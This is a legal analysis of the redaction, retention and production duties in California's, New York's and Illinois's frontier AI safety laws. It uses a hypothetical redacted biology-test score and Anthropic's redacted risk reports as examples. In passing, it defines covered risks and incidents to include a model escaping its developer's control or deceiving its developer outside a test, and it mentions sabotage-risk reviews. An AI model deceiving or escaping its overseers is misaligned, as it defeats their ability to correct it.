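# Record retention and unredacted-copy duties in frontier AI safety laws

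## What the laws ask developers to publish, keep and hand over

Frontier AI safety laws require developers of the largest artificial intelligence models to explain publicly how they guard against a catastrophe. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and all three follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary for its clients. Each law lets developers redact the safety documents they publish but requires them to keep the redacted text for five years. None contains a clause entitling a state official to read that text on request, although two earlier versions had one.

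### Who has to comply

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, gives the text of the California act. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

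Because of the revenue test, a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a model well past the computing threshold and have to publish little more than a short description of the product. The civil penalties for breaking the transparency rules also apply only to large frontier developers. California caps them at $1 million per violation. The cap is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave New York's law its present form, and under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

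These laws cover only catastrophic risks, so they don't apply to harms such as bias in a hiring tool. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human supervision, carrying out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

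### The documents that go on the website

A frontier AI framework is a company's own set of rules for catastrophic risk, and only large frontier developers need one. It describes how the company decides that a model has become dangerous (the "thresholds" in the statutes), what safeguards it then applies, when it brings in outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of models that its own staff use. The statutes list ten such topics and leave the content to the company. Committee staff at the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The company must still comply with its own framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.

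Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Most of the required contents are routine: the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They do not have to publish the underlying test logs, so even an unredacted report gives readers only a summary of the evidence. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, with the stated aim of making claims about models easier to verify.

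All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large frontier developer is following its framework. They exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. An overly optimistic transparency report can therefore be illegal, but someone has to compare it with the facts to show that it is false.

Some of those facts are dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped a tester grow a pathogen could help readers do the same, and a candid description of a weak safeguard could help them get around it. Other facts are commercial secrets. The statutes therefore allow redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe what kind of material it removed and why,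 as far as it can without revealing that material.

### One sentence and four duties

Four different duties are easy to confuse here: publishing a document, filing it with an agency, keeping it, and producing it when an official asks.

Suppose a large frontier developer is about to release a model. The passage on biological weapons in its draft transparency report includes this sentence: "With its refusals disabled, the model correctly answered 31 of 40 questions on hazardous laboratory steps; our framework sets the threshold at 30." A few lines later, the company states that the model is below its threshold for biological risk. Before the report goes online, someone at the company redacts the quoted sentence, citing public safety.

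Anyone can read the published report, but with the sentence redacted. Readers see a black bar, a note that the company withheld test details for public safety, and the reassuring claim further down. They cannot tell that the redacted sentence conflicts with that claim.

Filing means sending something to a state agency without waiting for a request. Developers file with the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois. Large frontier developers must send these agencies regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the *internal* use of their models. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer outside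 a test in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. No agency receives the sentence about the 40 questions, because it comes from a test for a public release and no incident has occurred.

Because the company redacted the sentence, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. It keeps this information on its own premises, and nobody else has to look at it. If the company had instead removed the sentence from the draft and published a summary with no visible redaction, the redaction clause would not have required it to keep anything.

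A production duty would require the company to hand over a kept record when an official asked for it. California's legislature once passed such a duty in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). The bill required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety and security protocol, a forerunner of today's framework, and to give the state attorney general access to it. New York's law as first signed had a similar clause covering both the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Both clauses concerned the protocol, so they would have covered the sentence about the 40 questions only if the company had included it there.

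The laws enacted so far have no equivalent provision for redacted text, so an attorney general who wants to read it must use general investigative powers. Illinois comes closest to giving an outsider access. From 2028, an independent auditor may read the unredacted versions of what a large frontier developer publishes, but the law gives the attorney general access to the auditor's report only "with redactions".

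### How the laws developed

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a rewrite with lawmakers, and she signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

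| Law | Fate | Start date | Official access to unredacted text on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | None | Yes, for the safety and security protocol |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | No clause |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Signed 19 December 2025 | Replaced by the amendment | Yes, for the safety and security protocol |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | No clause |
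| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | No clause; officials may ask for the audit report, with redactions |

Legislatures have twice passed a text with a production duty, and both times the text that replaced it had none. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the New York rewrite also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The cap for a first violation is $1 million, where the original act allowed $10 million, and the cap for later violations fell from $30 million to $3 million. The new office may write rules that add reporting requirements, and the statute gives the transmission of frameworks to the office as an example. Such a rule could restore some official access without a new law, but a framework contains a company's procedures, not its test results.

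The Illinois act sets a date of 1 January 2028 only for the framework and the audit, although Dougherty gives that date for the whole law. The clause on transparency reports has no date of its own, so it should apply when the act takes effect a year earlier.

### Federal preemption

Congress could override much of this, because a valid federal statute displaces conflicting state law (preemption). SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no such statute. Keith (2026), writing on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes the states as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". CNA reported in September that no broad federal rule requires AI developers to publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, so the state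 laws do not duplicate one.

Federal officials have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The administration then acted without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute, and EPIC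 disputes that a president or an agency can preempt state law.

The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced on 23 July would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Record keeping is not on that list. But the state retention duties exist only as a condition of redacting a published document, so if the publication duties fell, the retention duties would presumably fall with them. (The word "new" may spare laws already in force.)

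On 19 November Trahan outlined a different approach, "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would survive. That would be much better for the three state laws, depending on who decides what counts as more protective. She has not released the full text. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Democrats take over both chambers in January. For now the state laws stand, and a fourth may join them. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols and incident reports that he withdrew earlier in the year.

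### Trust, and the means to verify

Supporters of this kind of law expect somebody to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to verify what the companies claim. That description fits incident reports and quarterly summaries, which officials receive, but it is harder to apply to the redacted text. In the invented example, the company's public claim was false, and the company itself held the proof, which it could lawfully delete after five years.

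The duty to preserve the proof may make a company more careful about what it claims, but only if the company expects someone to come and look. It is unclear whether a file that nobody routinely opens can be used to verify a developer's public statements, or only to help punish a violation that came to light in some other way.

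## Which records must be kept, and for how long

Two of the five state texts, SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, required developers to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, but neither is in force today. The retention duties in the other three laws cover only redacted text and, in Illinois, an auditor's yearly report.

The table lists each record covered by each text separately. The rows for the two lapsed texts are based on AGORA's copies, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The other rows are based on the statutory texts from AGORA, the New York State Assembly and the Illinois General Assembly. The fourth column lists only people who are given access by the text itself, though an attorney general may have other ways of getting a record.

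| Text | Record | Period | Who may see it | Test records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unredacted safety and security protocol, with dated revisions | While the model is available, plus five years | Attorney general on request; auditor | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Tests and results from the pre-release assessment | While the model is available, plus five years | Auditor, as necessary | Yes, in replicable detail |
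| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unredacted audit report | While the model is available, plus five years | Attorney general on request | No |
| RAISE Act, original section 1421 | Unredacted safety and security protocol, with dated revisions | Deployment plus five years | Attorney general and homeland security division on request, minus anything federal law requires the company to redact | No |
| RAISE Act, original section 1421 | Tests and results from any required assessment | Deployment plus five years | Nobody named | Yes, in replicable detail |
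| SB 53, section 22757.12(f) | Information redacted from a published document | Five years, with no start date | Nobody named | Only what the document contained |
| RAISE Act, amended (A9449) | Information redacted from a published document | Five years, with no start date | Nobody named | Only what the document contained |
| Illinois SB 315 | Information redacted from a published document | Five years, with no start date | Auditor, from 2028 | Only what the document contained |
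| Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted audit report | Deployment plus five years | Nobody named; officials receive a redacted version | No |

Even the two lapsed texts, SB 1047 and New York's original act, gave the attorney general no express right to see the test records, only the protocol and, under SB 1047, the audit report. SB 1047 partly compensated by letting the auditor read unredacted material and requiring a senior officer of the developer to send the attorney general a signed annual statement that included the outcome of the pre-release risk assessment. New York's original act had neither an auditor nor an annual statement. A developer there would have kept much fuller records than a Californian developer does now, but they would have been just as private, because no named outsider could have opened the test records.

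In Illinois, officials are entitled only to a redacted audit report, but another clause exempts any *unredacted* version "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General" from public-records requests. The drafters seem to have expected that officials might obtain one some other way.

### What New York removed

One of the two retention clauses in the original section 1421 covered the safety and security protocol. It required the company to keep an unredacted copy, "including records and dates of any updates or revisions", even if the company had redacted nothing from the public version. An investigator with that file could have seen which rules were in place when the company released a model, and whether it had loosened them shortly before.

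The other clause covered records of "the specific tests and test results" used in any assessment that the section or the company's own protocol required. Those records had to contain "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure".

In the hypothetical biology test, a note that the model had answered 31 of 40 questions correctly would not have met this standard. The company would presumably have had to keep the 40 questions, the marking scheme, the version of the model it tested, the method its staff used to disable refusals, and the number of attempts they allowed per question. With those, another laboratory could repeat the procedure, or at least judge whether it was sensible. The clause did not require the company to keep the model itself, so if the company had withdrawn the model, an outsider might have been unable to run the test on it.

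The clause also left some room for interpretation. Companies had to record the information "as and when reasonably possible", and the act did not define "sufficient detail". A company rushing to release a model could have claimed that keeping full notes was not reasonably possible at the time.

New York took this clause from California's SB 1047, following the wording almost exactly but widening it to cover the tests behind any assessment under the company's protocol, not just the assessment before release. New York left out SB 1047's requirement that developers write their protocols objectively and specifically enough for a third party to tell whether they had followed them. That requirement would have made the retained protocol much more useful to an investigator, who could have checked the company's conduct against it line by line.

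The amendment borrowed from California again. Bill A9449 repeals the whole article, including its testing clause, and inserts a new one that follows California's SB 53, which has no testing clause. The only retention rule left is part of one sentence in section 1421(5)(b), under which a developer that redacts a document "shall retain the unredacted information for five years". The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the official online version of the section, has the same wording, as does Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), last verified on 24 October.

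Measured against the original, the rewrite dropped:

- the duty to keep the full protocol even if the company had published all of it
- the dated history of revisions
- the test records
- the link between the retention period and the model's time in use
- a rule that someone who bought all the rights in a model also took on its developer's duties.

The last of these could matter over five years or more, because AI companies buy one another and sell parts of their businesses. The new text defines a frontier developer by who trained the model, so the duty seems to stay with the company that did the training, even if the files go to a buyer.

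Under the new act, an outsider can reconstruct part of a framework's revision history by saving each published version. But the act does not require the company to keep old versions or to publish changes it considers immaterial.

The amendments also expanded some of New York's requirements. The original act required companies to publish the protocol but no test results. The amended act requires large frontier developers to publish a summary of the results for each new model. It also applies the retention clause to every document published under the section, and to smaller frontier developers as well as large ones. For the biology test, the company must now publish a summary, but it need only keep a private record of what it redacted from that summary, rather than the full record the original act required.

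The original arrangement was clearly better for someone trying to check the company's claim years later, because a summary can only be checked against the evidence it describes.

The amendments to New York's act probably dropped the testing clause because California's SB 53 had no equivalent, not because anyone had made a case against keeping test records. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the memorandum that Governor Hochul issued when she signed the original act. She objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to the law firm, the amendments met her concerns by aligning the act with California's. Her objection fits the act's ban on deploying a model that creates an "unreasonable risk" better than it fits a requirement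 to record tests.

New York's new oversight office could try to restore the record-retention clause by regulation, but the statute invites it to consider extra requirements for "reporting or publication", not retention. The office would have to rely on its general power to adopt rules "as needed", and a developer could object that it was reviving a duty the legislature had just repealed.

### Eight days in March 2026

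The original New York act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so that day was 19 March 2026. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, a free online copy of the original section, lists the same effective date.

The amendment came slightly too late to prevent this. It passed the second chamber on 11 March, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March. The section that changes the original act's start date to 1 January 2027 took effect on the day she signed, and nothing in it backdates the change.

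Going by the wording of the two acts, the original retention duties were in force from 19 March to 26 March. Davis Wright Tremaine and Morrison Foerster both give January 2027 as the date for the amended law and do not discuss the gap.

The eight days when the act was in force probably made no practical difference. Its duties applied to a large developer "before deploying a frontier model", so the most natural reading is that they covered only a company that launched one in New York during those days. Such a company would have had to keep its test records until five years after the model's withdrawal, but the legislature then postponed the act and arranged to repeal its text. The amendment has no clause on whether the attorney general could still bring a case about those eight days, so that would depend on New York's general rules for statutes that the legislature has changed.

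Neither version has been in force since 27 March. Until January 2027, the only one of these retention duties that binds anyone is the one in SB 53.

### Redacting a finding and leaving it out

SB 53's retention duty applies only if "a frontier developer redacts information in a document", so it does not cover a finding that the developer never included.

Suppose two companies each score 31 on a biology test with a threshold of 30, and neither wants the public to know. The first company includes the score in its transparency report but redacts it. It must show readers that something is missing, give a reason, and keep the unredacted sentence for five years. The second company writes, "We tested the model's knowledge of hazardous laboratory work and judged it to be below our threshold." Because nothing in this report is redacted, SB 53's retention clause does not prevent the company from deleting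 the test results the same day.

The clause therefore puts the heavier burden on the more candid company, and it gives companies a reason to write a short summary instead of a long one with redactions. The clause requires even the first company to keep only the sentence, because the questions, answers and logs were never in the document.

SB 1047 and New York's original act did not create this incentive, because both would have required a company to keep its test records regardless of what it published. Leaving a finding out of a summary would not have let the company destroy the evidence.

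Commentators agree that the retention duty applies only if a developer redacts. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the July 2025 draft, states that a developer that redacts must describe the redaction and keep the unredacted information. Morrison Foerster, writing about New York's identical clause, also applies the five-year retention period to redactions in the transparency report. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* mentions "recordkeeping requirements" only as a condition of redacting.

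Davis Wright Tremaine goes a little further, advising clients to prepare procedures for "retaining unredacted versions of documents for five years". This is broader than the statute, which refers to unredacted information, so a company could comply by keeping a file of the removed sentences. But a document has an unredacted version only if someone has redacted it, so this advice doesn't cover omissions either. None of these commentators discusses a company that leaves a finding out. They support the reading that the duty applies only when something has been redacted, but the conclusion that it doesn't cover omissions is an inference from the text.

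That inference assumes that a summary is not a redacted version of the longer internal assessment. If it were, everything the summary leaves out would count as a redaction, and the company would have to keep all of it. The wording of the section supports the assumption. The clause allows redactions to the documents a developer publishes "to comply with this section", and the section requires it to publish a summary. The developer must also describe each redaction in the published version, so if every omission counted, a two-page summary of a 200-page assessment would need notes on the other 198 pages. The legislature is unlikely to have intended that when it asked for summaries.

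Other parts of the law may restrict what a company publishes about its results, but they don't require it to keep the test record. The transparency report must summarize the results of the company's assessments, and a summary that omits the one result above the threshold may not be a proper summary. The second company's statement about being below the threshold may also be materially misleading. But an official would need the test record to show that the summary was incomplete or the statement misleading.

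New York's original act was also stronger on this point. It prohibited a large developer from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in its documents. The amended act and SB 53 prohibit false or misleading statements but do not mention omissions. This difference may not matter for the second company, because its statement was wrong, but it could matter for a third company that publishes a bland account of its testing and never claims to be below any threshold.

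Companies may have other reasons to keep their test records:

- A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework promises to archive test results, deleting them breaks the framework, and that can lead to a penalty. No state requires the framework to contain such a promise.
- The New York and Illinois acts both state that their duties add to duties under other laws and do not replace them, so a separate law or a court order could require a company to keep the same files.
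- A company that expects to rely on the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would be foolish to throw away the tests behind its statement.

The last reason probably matters most in practice, at least for a company whose tests went well. A company with a bad result has the opposite incentive, and its records are the ones an official would most want to read.

SB 53's retention duty narrowed as the bill moved through the legislature, although the five-year period stayed the same. The July 2025 draft required developers to publish "the results of any risk assessment", while the enacted law requires summaries of the assessments and their results. Under the draft, a company could hardly have left out the score of 31 without failing to publish a result. To hide the score, it would have had to redact it and then keep it for five years. The enacted law makes it easier to leave such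 a result out of a summary without redacting it, and so without having to keep it.

The committee's analysis shows two more losses of this kind. The draft required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from *internal* use, and its redaction clause expressly covered those reports. The enacted law instead has developers send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services. The redaction clause applies only when a developer publishes a document, so it no longer covers these assessments. As a result, the state holds a summary of an assessment that SB 53 does not require the company to keep. New York and Illinois have the same arrangement.

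The draft would also have required companies to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. A company without replicable records would have had to disclose that publicly, though the draft would not have required it to keep such records. The enacted list of framework topics omits this requirement.

### When the five years begin

SB 53 requires a company to keep redacted information "for five years" but gives no starting date. The amended New York act and the Illinois redaction clause also omit one. The date when a file may be deleted can therefore vary by several years, depending on when the period is assumed to start.

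Suppose a company runs its biology test on 1 December 2025, publishes a redacted transparency report on 1 March 2026, and withdraws the model from the market on 1 March 2029. Only SB 53 applied on the day of publication, but the same dates can be used to compare the other texts' rules.

| Five years counted from | Duty ends | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The test, 1 December 2025 | 1 December 2030 | A possible reading of SB 53, but a strained one |
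| Publication, 1 March 2026 | 1 March 2031 | The most natural reading of SB 53 |
| Withdrawal, 1 March 2029 | 1 March 2034 | SB 1047; original RAISE Act, if the company's own staff stop using the model on the same day |

Publication is the most natural starting point because the duty does not exist until the company publishes a redacted document. Counting from the test would let part of the period run out before the duty existed. Counting from withdrawal would give the longest protection, but SB 53's redaction clause does not mention withdrawal, whereas the earlier SB 1047 stated such a rule explicitly.

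The three-year difference between 2031 and 2034 is the time the model spent on the market. If a model stays available for *d* years, a rule that requires keeping records for the deployment period plus five years always gives officials five years after withdrawal to find the record. A fixed five-year rule leaves 5 − *d* years, which is two in the example. For a model available for six years it is minus one, so the company could delete the redacted finding while customers were still using the model. If misuse in that sixth year led an official to ask what the company knew at release, the company could lawfully answer that it no longer had the record.

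A company that keeps modifying its model will extend the retention period without meaning to, because each substantially modified version needs a new transparency report. If the company releases one on 1 March 2028 and redacts the same sentence again, it must keep the information redacted from that report until 1 March 2033. For a finding that appears only in the first report, the period still ends in 2031.

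The statute doesn't settle when the five-year period starts for a framework, which can stay on a company's website for years. Suppose a company publishes a framework in March 2026 with a paragraph blacked out, and never changes it enough to have to republish it. If the period starts on the first day of publication, the company may delete the unredacted paragraph in March 2031, even if the redacted version is still online. But one could argue that a company keeps publishing a document for as long as it leaves it online, so the five years would start only when it takes the document down. The question matters more for rules the company has abandoned, since it would be unlikely to delete a rule it still has to follow.

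The longer periods are also uncertain because they depend on when deployment ends. New York's original act defined deployment to include a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. If the company in the example had withdrawn the model from customers in 2029 but let its engineers use it for everyday work until 1 March 2031, the duty would have lasted until 1 March 2036. SB 1047 counted the time a model was available for "commercial, public, or foreseeably public use". That time may never end if anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because the developer cannot recall the copies.

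Illinois applies the longer period to only one record, the unredacted audit report, which the company must keep "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) paraphrases this as the life of *the* model plus five years, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* keeps the statute's "a frontier model". The difference matters because the audit examines a company's compliance over a year and may cover several models, so it is not obvious which one "the model" would be. Read literally, the statute could mean *any* frontier model, in which case a company that always has one deployed could never discard an audit report.

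On either reading, Illinois requires companies to keep an auditor's conclusions for longer than the evidence behind them. If an auditor reads the redacted sentence in the example in 2028 and writes a report about it, the company may delete the sentence in March 2031 but must keep the report until at least March 2034. The auditor might not have a copy of the sentence, because the act lets the company stop auditors from taking notes or keeping documents. An official who obtained the unredacted audit report in 2032 could read the auditor's opinion of the company's biology test but might have no way to check whether it was right.

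## What may be redacted, and who checks the redactions

A developer that wants to black out part of a published safety document needs nobody's permission. The procedure in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has four steps, and the developer carries out all of them:

1. It decides that a redaction is "necessary" to protect one of the interests the act lists.
2. It removes the passage from the version it publishes.
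3. In that version, it describes "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting.
4. It keeps the removed information for five years.

No official approves the redactions or compares the two versions. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it, but the act does not require it to review frameworks or transparency reports. New York and Illinois use the same procedure, whereas developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice send full texts to the EU's AI Office.

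### The permitted grounds

The three enacted laws allow redactions on the same list of grounds, which differs from the list in the original version of the RAISE Act, the State of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

| Ground | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Original RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Yes | Yes |
| Public safety | Yes | Yes, for risks the developer can reasonably predict |
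| The developer's cybersecurity | Yes | No |
| National security | Yes | No |
| Compliance with other laws | Yes | Yes, for information those laws keep confidential or control |
| Privacy of employees or customers | No | Yes |
| Must the developer explain the redaction? | Yes | No |

The last row matters more than the differences between the grounds for redaction. New York's original act would have let redactions go unexplained to readers. The rewrite required an explanation but removed officials' right to ask for the unredacted text.

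The word "necessary" is the main limit on what a company may remove. In the invented biology test, the 40 questions might help someone grow a pathogen, but the redacted score of 31 reveals no laboratory techniques. The company could reply that a high score attracts people with bad intentions to the model. That is a fair point about some results, but it doesn't justify the company's claim a few lines later that the model is below its threshold.

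The trade-secret ground is harder to police. SB 53 doesn't define "trade secret." New York's original act defined it as information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A competitor could profit from learning that a rival's model had failed a safety test, so a company might argue that an embarrassing score is itself a trade secret. A court might well reject that argument, but only if somebody brought a case. SB 53 also doesn't require the company to weigh its secret against the public's interest in knowing, so the company may make any redaction necessary to protect a genuine trade secret, however important the passage is.

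Starting in 2028, the Illinois auditors could catch some needless redactions. An auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and any material deviations from it, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The redaction rule is part of the act, so an auditor ought to report a needless redaction, at least if it is material. But the developer could redact that finding before the audit report reached the public or the state. It would still have to publish what Latham & Watkins calls a high-level summary of the findings, but that summary might not mention the problem.

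### How an outsider could notice an excessive redaction

A reader who has only the public version can check whether the stated reason for a redaction fits the surrounding text. A trade-secret claim is plausible in a passage on how a company trains its models, but much less so in one on whether the company followed its own framework. Readers can also check what competitors publish, because a company will struggle to explain why a type of test score is too dangerous to publish if competitors publish theirs.

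The best way to check redactions may be to compare a company's own documents. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives an example in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had surveyed 16 of its staff about its model Claude Opus 4.6. Its risk report said that none of them believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But the system card, a longer document Anthropic published about the same model, said that three had initially thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the risk report's summary overstated the result, though nothing had been redacted. The same kind of comparison would reveal a figure that a company had redacted in one document but published in another.

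These methods fail when the company is consistent, so readers then rely heavily on its explanation for the redaction. "Withheld for public safety" is nearly useless, because it could justify removing either a recipe for nerve gas or a bad score. A useful explanation of the biology redaction might read: "We removed one sentence, which gives the model's score on a test of laboratory knowledge and our threshold for that test. We believe the score would help people choose a model to misuse. Our conclusion about biological risk depends on that score."

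The first two sentences of that note give the character and justification of the redaction, as SB 53 already requires. A reader could see that the missing text was a result, not a method, and could dispute the reason for removing it. The third sentence, which the statute doesn't require, would warn readers that they couldn't check the company's conclusion from the public version. An official with limited time could use such warnings to decide which redactions to ask about first.

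American courts dealt with a similar problem under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone can request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses, but the requester then has to argue about documents that only the agency has read. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The commission refused and defended its decision with a general statement that the documents were exempt. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this was not enough. It required the government to itemize what it was withholding, give a specific reason for each part, and separate out whatever it could release. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index.

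SB 53's description of each redaction resembles an entry in a Vaughn index. One advantage is that a developer must supply it at publication, while an agency usually prepares an index only after someone has sued. But an agency writes its index for a judge and must prove that its exemption applies. A judge who finds an entry too vague can demand a better one, read the document in private or order the agency to release it. SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to review redactions this way. If a developer labels every redaction "trade secret", a dissatisfied reader can complain to the attorney general, but the attorney general hasn't seen the redacted text either.

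### Redactions in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's redactions are the best documented of any frontier developer's, though other companies may behave differently. They appear in its risk reports, which are much more detailed than the summaries SB 53 requires. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out its rules for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic commits to publishing a report every three to six months. It also promises to disclose every redaction and to try to justify each one briefly, but warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

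Anthropic's policy allows redactions on wider grounds than SB 53 does. Anthropic may redact to protect personal privacy, to honour a contract with another company, or to keep business information confidential, and the policy says its list of reasons is not complete. SB 53 would permit such redactions only if the information was also a trade secret or another of the statute's grounds applied.

This mismatch may be lawful, because SB 53's redaction rule covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the act. If a risk report is voluntary, the company can redact whatever it likes, and the act doesn't require it to keep the removed text. If the company relies on the same report for the summaries the act requires, the act's permitted grounds for redaction should apply, at least to those parts.

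The sabotage report on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and the later risk report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview carry almost the same general notice that the company removed some text because it would make misuse easier, and other text because it was commercially sensitive and publishing it had too little public benefit. Readers can't tell from the notice alone which reason applies to which passage, but the Opus 4.6 report gives the reason in a footnote at each of its five redactions.

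Readers can learn less from other redactions. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one item as "Appendix redacted", with no title. It comes just before an appendix on the security of model weights, so it may also cover security, but that is a guess.

Anthropic's August 2026 report removed an entire incident. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the report and then published the review, which The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The review rated the missing incident among the most informative about the model's alignment (roughly, whether its aims match those its developer intended). It argued that Anthropic could have printed an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The company deserves credit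 for publishing them, but a review by its own model is hardly an outside check. If SB 53 applied and a summary was possible, as the review argued, redacting the whole incident would also fail the act's test of necessity.

### What METR saw

METR has read the full text of two Anthropic reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own will contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Opus 4 and 4.1, and the review mentioned earlier covers Opus 4.6. A third METR review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covers one section of the February report. The reviewers signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked each review for confidential details before publication.

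| Report under review | What the reviewers could read | Their view of the redactions | Anthropic's control over the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1 | Both versions of the report, an internal critique, samples of test data, answers to a checklist | Justified on balance | Check for confidential details; no changes |
| Opus 4.6 | Full text, an internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Little public benefit in disclosing any of the five, though part of one could have been published | The same check, plus a veto; reviewers reworded one minor point |
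| February 2026, automated research | A further non-public document and the staff survey's questions | No redactions to judge | The same check, plus a veto; no changes |

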